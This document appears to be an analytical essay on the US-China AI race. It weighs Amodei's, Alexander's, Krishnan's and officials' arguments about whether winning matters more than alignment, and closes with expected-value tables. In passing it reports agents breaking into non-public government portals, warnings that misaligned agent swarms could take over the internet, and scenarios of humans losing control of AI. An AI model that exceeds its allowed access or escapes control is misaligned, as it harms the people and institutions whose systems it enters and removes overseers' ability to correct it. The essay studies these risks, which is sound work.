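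Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence while trying to set a good example on safety, and that this encourages other companies to do both. Amodei argues in defence that a leading company has more influence over the others, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei proposed that everyone slow down. A slowdown that preserved the companies' ranking would benefit the leader. This conflict of interest is a good reason for governments rather than companies to set the pace, but it doesn't show that the pace is safe.

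A government with a lead might not use it to slow down and make AI safer. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI alert system in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If a president treats any slowdown as a threat to the lead, a longer lead will not improve safety much.

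### The talks between America and China

During Xi's state visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz reported that the White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence". But China's State Council called it AI in an otherwise almost identical announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

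The channel could be useful even if both countries keep racing. Parrack reports that OpenAI's agents got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia and an app for parks in New South Wales. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack by the American government. If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry during a crisis over Taiwan, the Chinese government might well have suspected an attack. A quick warning from the American government could then have prevented retaliation.

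On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share testing methods and ways of keeping people in command of advanced models. Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen the following week, around a regional summit on 18 and 19 November. On the eve of the summit, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It was also unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

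A communication channel between the two governments helps only if both use it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Either government might also hesitate to report a dangerous failure at one of its own companies, because a warning would reveal what the company had been building.

Sharing test methods could make both countries' AI safer without requiring much trust between them. It would do less to stop a race, because neither government has promised to slow down and the talks include no announced way to check whether either is holding back. In Katzke and Futerman's terms, each country would still have to guess what the other was doing, though it might guess better if officials who had worked together on testing knew whom to call.

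## Do calls to win the race rest on unstated assumptions?

Many officials who refuse to slow down because of China also think warnings about AI are exaggerated. In a 2023 Astral Codex Ten essay on technology races, Scott Alexander argued that these two opinions do not fit together. He suspected people had picked up talk of an "AI race" from transhumanists without asking "what assumptions it commits them to".

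Some transhumanists cared who built advanced AI first because they thought misaligned AI could destroy humanity, so they wanted companies that cared about alignment to get ahead of companies that did not. Others cared because they thought self-improving AI could produce thousands of years of progress in a few years. Both reasons depend on AI being more than an ordinary technology.

Alexander's argument goes roughly as follows:

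1. AI is either an ordinary technology, like electricity or the stealth bomber, or one that takes off very fast.
2. If it is ordinary, coming second is tolerable, because the follower can copy the leader.
3. If it takes off very fast, people will probably lose control of it, so alignment matters more than who is first.
4. So nobody can consistently dismiss alignment and also insist on winning.

President Trump came close to the position Alexander attacks when he spoke to reporters in Ireland in September 2026. According to an Associated Press story carried by ABC11, he accused unnamed "negative forces" of "bringing up things that won't happen" and said that "whoever wins AI wins". He didn't dismiss safety entirely, since he accepted that AI needed some regulation. But if the worst things won't happen because AI will never be that powerful, it is hard to see why winning would matter so much.

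### Is coming second tolerable?

Some of Alexander's readers disputed his history. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that electricity, cars and computers had all been races, and that the winners kept their advantage for decades. America led in cars from about 1900 until the 1960s, through both world wars. In the second, the Americans had more trucks than horses, while the reverse was true of the Germans. When Alexander asked how to tell whether a country had lost a race or had just caught up later, the commenter answered that the Germans who lost those wars were certainly not happy about it.

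Other readers replied that Germany had few trucks because it had less industry and less oil than its enemies. The example is also weak evidence for the value of being first, because Karl Benz built his car in Germany but America got ahead by mass-producing them.

A gradual advantage can still be worth competing for. Britain's industrial lead helped it defeat China in the First Opium War, and AI might one day let a single country outgrow the rest. Governments routinely compete over ordinary technologies. Since Alexander wrote his essay, the United States has put a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars and restricted Chinese software in cars on national security grounds, but it has not dropped crash tests to help American carmakers keep up.

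Alexander's second premise is roughly right for a country like the United States, which could come second in an ordinary technology and lose money and influence but keep its independence. It is less convincing for a country that cannot defend itself, like China in 1839.

### Could a takeoff last months?

Alexander's first premise leaves out a takeoff that lasts months. In the case he describes, AI rewrites itself many times in one night and nobody has time to debug it. A takeoff over six months or a year might leave time for testing and still be fast enough to turn a short lead into a large one.

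Amodei seems to expect something like this. In September, he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He still believes people can build AI safely, and said in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also thinks governments can influence the speed of the takeoff. One of his five principles for AI legislation is speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

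Testing uses up a country's lead. Suppose a takeoff consists of ten generations of AI, each of which takes a month to build. A country that rushed would finish in ten months. A country that waited two months after each of the first nine generations to test it, which is about the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require, would finish in 28 months. To finish first, it would need a lead of more than 18 months.

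American companies lead by two to four months. With a four-month lead, they could wait just under two weeks after each generation, close to the 14 days Anthropic has volunteered to try. A takeoff lasting months is therefore a reasonable answer to Alexander, but it is a much better argument for a long lead or an agreement with China than for a sprint.

### What if AI is easy to control?

Someone could also reject Alexander's third premise and hold that AI will take off fast but its developers will easily control it. That person could dismiss alignment and insist on winning the race without contradiction. Alexander thinks this combination is unlikely, and argues that even then, almost any ruler with a superintelligence would let people live well.

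Not everyone at the leading companies thinks control will be easy. After the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September over the dangers of AI, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed with him. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Someone who accepts Hubinger's figure could still think people will probably keep control, but could hardly treat alignment as a minor issue.

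Most people are unsure what kind of technology AI is, and they can reasonably act on a mixture of scenarios. A president who saw a 20% chance of a fast takeoff might restrict chip exports in case it happened. So people can have good reason to care about the race without believing in scenarios that sound like science fiction. This does not justify dismissing alignment, though, because people are most likely to lose control of AI in the same scenarios where being first matters most.

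### Alexander's later essay and Krishnan's reply

In November 2025 Alexander sounded more like the people he had criticised. He wrote in an Astral Codex Ten essay on AI safety and China that the more important AI is, "the more important it is that the free world get it first". Two years earlier he had said he had trouble worrying about who controlled an aligned superintelligence. He explained in a footnote to the 2025 essay that he was accepting the idea of a race for the sake of argument. But he also wrote that people who worry about AI safety "actually want to win the race with China", because they do not want dictators to have superintelligence.

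In both essays, Alexander opposes sacrificing safety to win the race, but for different reasons. In 2023 he thought survival mattered more than who won. In 2025 he argued that safety rules would hardly slow America down. He guessed that the required tests would cost a company about $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more it might spend training its next model. People at AI companies told him that complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, so he raised his estimate to 1% and allowed another 1% for future rules. If America could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, these costs would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

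He also noticed that some people who say safety rules would lose the race, such as David Sacks, want to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, which would shrink America's lead far more than the rules would.

In his reply to Alexander, Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's points but thinks the direct cost of a rule is a poor guide to how much it slows a company down. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but Krishnan thinks it slows the business by much more than that, though he accepts that it also prevents enough trouble to be worth having. He also thinks China's apparent lack of interest in superintelligence could change quickly, because the Communist Party has often redirected huge sums to new priorities.

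Krishnan's broader objection is that Alexander's conclusion holds in only some possible futures. He lists five things that matter:

- how fast takeoff is
- how hard alignment is
- how many companies or countries have the most advanced AI
- how much regulation slows development
- how quickly China catches up

Five factors with four possible levels each would give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Krishnan thinks Alexander's argument depends on recursive self-improvement being important enough to worry about but not so important that speed matters. He says losing the race in a world of "mundane AI" would make America like Europe, which is "not that bad", but "losing is forever" if AI is godlike.

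But Krishnan makes an assumption of his own. In his decision tree, the result is a disaster if AI improves itself, the race is close and safety rules slow America down. The tree leaves out whether America could have controlled the AI it would otherwise have built first, even though the difficulty of alignment is on his list. If America could not have controlled it, slowing down might have been the better choice.

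One of his readers doubts that losing the race would be permanent, even if AI improves itself. Suppose an American AI starts improving itself and doubles in capability every four weeks. A Chinese AI starts from the same level 12 weeks later but doubles every three weeks. The American AI is eight times as capable when the Chinese one starts, but the Chinese one catches up 36 weeks later. The reader admits that America might use its temporary lead to stop China from catching up, perhaps by buying all the chips.

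### Checking three calls to win

Anyone who says a country must win the race should be able to answer four questions about the lead they want. The table compares the answers in Bessent's September remarks, Anthropic's policy paper on 2028, and Amodei's September essay.

| Question | Bessent | Anthropic | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the lead in? | "AI" | Mainly models, but also adoption, exports and political stability | "AI", with drones as an example |
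| How fast is takeoff? | No answer | Progress is accelerating, with transformative AI by 2028 | AI has begun to speed up its own development |
| Who keeps control? | No answer | Mostly assumes that the AI's owners do | Doubts that Chinese projects would |
| How long does the lead last? | Implies forever | 12 to 24 months, and growing | No answer |

Bessent leaves the most assumptions unstated, though he was speaking at a news event rather than writing a policy paper. His full sentence was that if China were "to pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter". That describes a growing Chinese lead, which is worse for America than China reaching some milestone first. CNN Chile's *Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that he also said a Chinese lead would make America's strategic strengths irrelevant, and that even military spending would no longer protect the country.

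For that to be true, Chinese AI would probably have to overcome America's nuclear deterrent, which would be very hard without something like a fast takeoff. The Chinese government would also have to keep control of the AI. In June, Bessent had already said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He therefore seems to consider it a bigger risk than America losing control of its own AI, but he has not explained why. By November he was also promoting talks with China about the risks the two countries share (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*).

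Anthropic answers more of the questions, naming four kinds of lead and giving a length for the most important one. It is less clear about takeoff. It says the competition has no finish line, which suggests a gradual contest, but it also expects AI to help build its successors and turn an advantage in compute into a durable lead.

Anthropic worries that a close race could lead companies to skip safety measures, but in both of its scenarios for 2028, AI does what its owners want. American AI helps defend American networks, and Chinese AI helps the Communist Party break into them. Yet four months after Anthropic published the scenarios, Amodei warned that a swarm of misaligned agents might soon be able to take over the internet.

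### Does Amodei assume that AI stays obedient?

Amodei warns that AI might escape human control, but Bauschard accuses him of forgetting this when he turns to China and assuming that AI will remain an obedient tool of familiar governments. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, minerals and alliances unimportant.

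The accusation is partly unfair, because Amodei considers both the case in which China loses control of its AI and the case in which it does not. In the passage Bauschard quotes, he says that Chinese projects would run alignment risks, and that they could dominate democracies militarily "even if they avoid those risks". But he is much less worried about American companies, even though OpenAI's failure to control its agents was one of his reasons for writing the essay.

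Bauschard's argument is stronger when he asks what the lead is in. He lists 12 possibilities, including cyber defence, robotics, energy and technical education, and points out that different countries could lead in each. Even the best model might be American in September and Chinese in October. He also asks whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, can survive countermeasures, and can be used by a country on a large scale.

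Bauschard also gives an example of a lead that would worry him. China would have a serious strategic advantage if it could use AI to attack American weapons and infrastructure, and American systems could not detect the attacks or recover from them. Amodei's example of AI-driven drones would be more convincing with this much detail. Bauschard still agrees with Amodei that America cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues.

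### Who does state their assumptions?

Aschenbrenner, who made one of the most complete cases for an American victory, answers all four questions and admits that he does not know what China's leaders intend. His forecasts may be wrong, but readers can see which assumptions his conclusion depends on.

Lifland, by contrast, doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence, even if AI helps with the research, so he wants to seek an agreement with China before considering a race. Someone who thought two years would be enough could accept the rest of his reasoning and reach a different conclusion.

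Parrack assumes from the start that slowing down would be good for safety, and asks only whether America could afford it. By slowing down he means doing less research than possible while continuing to put AI to use. His answer relies on his estimate that America has nine times China's compute. If China spent half of its compute on AI research and America spent the same amount, America would have 17 times as much left for everything else:

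(9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 17

America could use the rest of its compute to run AI workers in its economy and armed forces, even if its models were no better than China's. This advantage does not require a fast takeoff. Parrack also says his argument could be undermined if China pooled its compute while American companies kept theirs separate, if export controls failed, or if America accidentally slowed down too much.

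### Adding up the scenarios

An example with invented numbers shows how these assumptions affect how much it matters overall which country is first. Suppose that America being first is worth nothing to its supporters if people lose control of AI, 50 points if one country controls a superintelligence, 2 points if AI spreads gradually among many countries, and 4 points if it gives one country a narrow military advantage. The 50 points could be the difference between an American-led future worth 100 and a Chinese-led one worth 50. For simplicity, suppose also that the probabilities of the scenarios don't depend on which country is first.

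Ann thinks there is a 60% chance of a fast takeoff, and a 60% chance that people would keep control if it happened. Ben puts both chances at 10%, which is closer to Alexander's view. Ann and Ben both think that people would keep control in a slow takeoff and that the two slow scenarios are equally likely.

| Scenario | Stake | Ann's probability | Ann's weighted stake | Ben's probability | Ben's weighted stake |
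|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeoff | 0 | 24% | 0 | 9% | 0 |
| Aligned singleton | 50 | 36% | 18 | 1% | 0.5 |
| Multipolar slow takeoff | 2 | 20% | 0.4 | 45% | 0.9 |
| Narrow military advantage | 4 | 20% | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8 |
| Total | | 100% | 19.2 | 100% | 3.2 |

Being first matters six times as much to Ann as to Ben, and nearly all of her total comes from the aligned singleton. To see which belief matters more, change one at a time:

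| Chance of fast takeoff | Chance of control in a fast takeoff | Total stake |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 19.2 |
| 10% | 60% | 5.7 |
| 60% | 10% | 4.2 |
| 10% | 10% | 3.2 |

Changing the belief about control affects the total most, whether we start from Ann's view or Ben's. If Ann came to expect a slow takeoff, being first would still have some value, as it does in both slow scenarios, but it would have almost none if she came to expect people to lose control in a fast takeoff. If Ben became convinced that takeoff would be fast but still expected people to lose control, his total would rise by only one point.

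Ann's total also depends heavily on how much better she thinks an American singleton would be than a Chinese one. If she put the difference at 20 points instead of 50, her total would fall to 8.4. If she accepted Alexander's argument about abundance almost completely and put the difference at 2 points, her total would fall to 1.9, a bigger drop than from either change in the table. Ben's total would hardly change, because he thinks a singleton is so unlikely.

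Even with her original beliefs, Ann has good reason to care about alignment. Raising America's chance of being first by ten percentage points would add 1.9 points to the expected value of the future. Raising the chance of control in a fast takeoff by ten percentage points would add 6 points if America was first and 3 if China was. She might still spend more effort on the race if she thought the chance of control was much harder to raise, but she would need to explain why.
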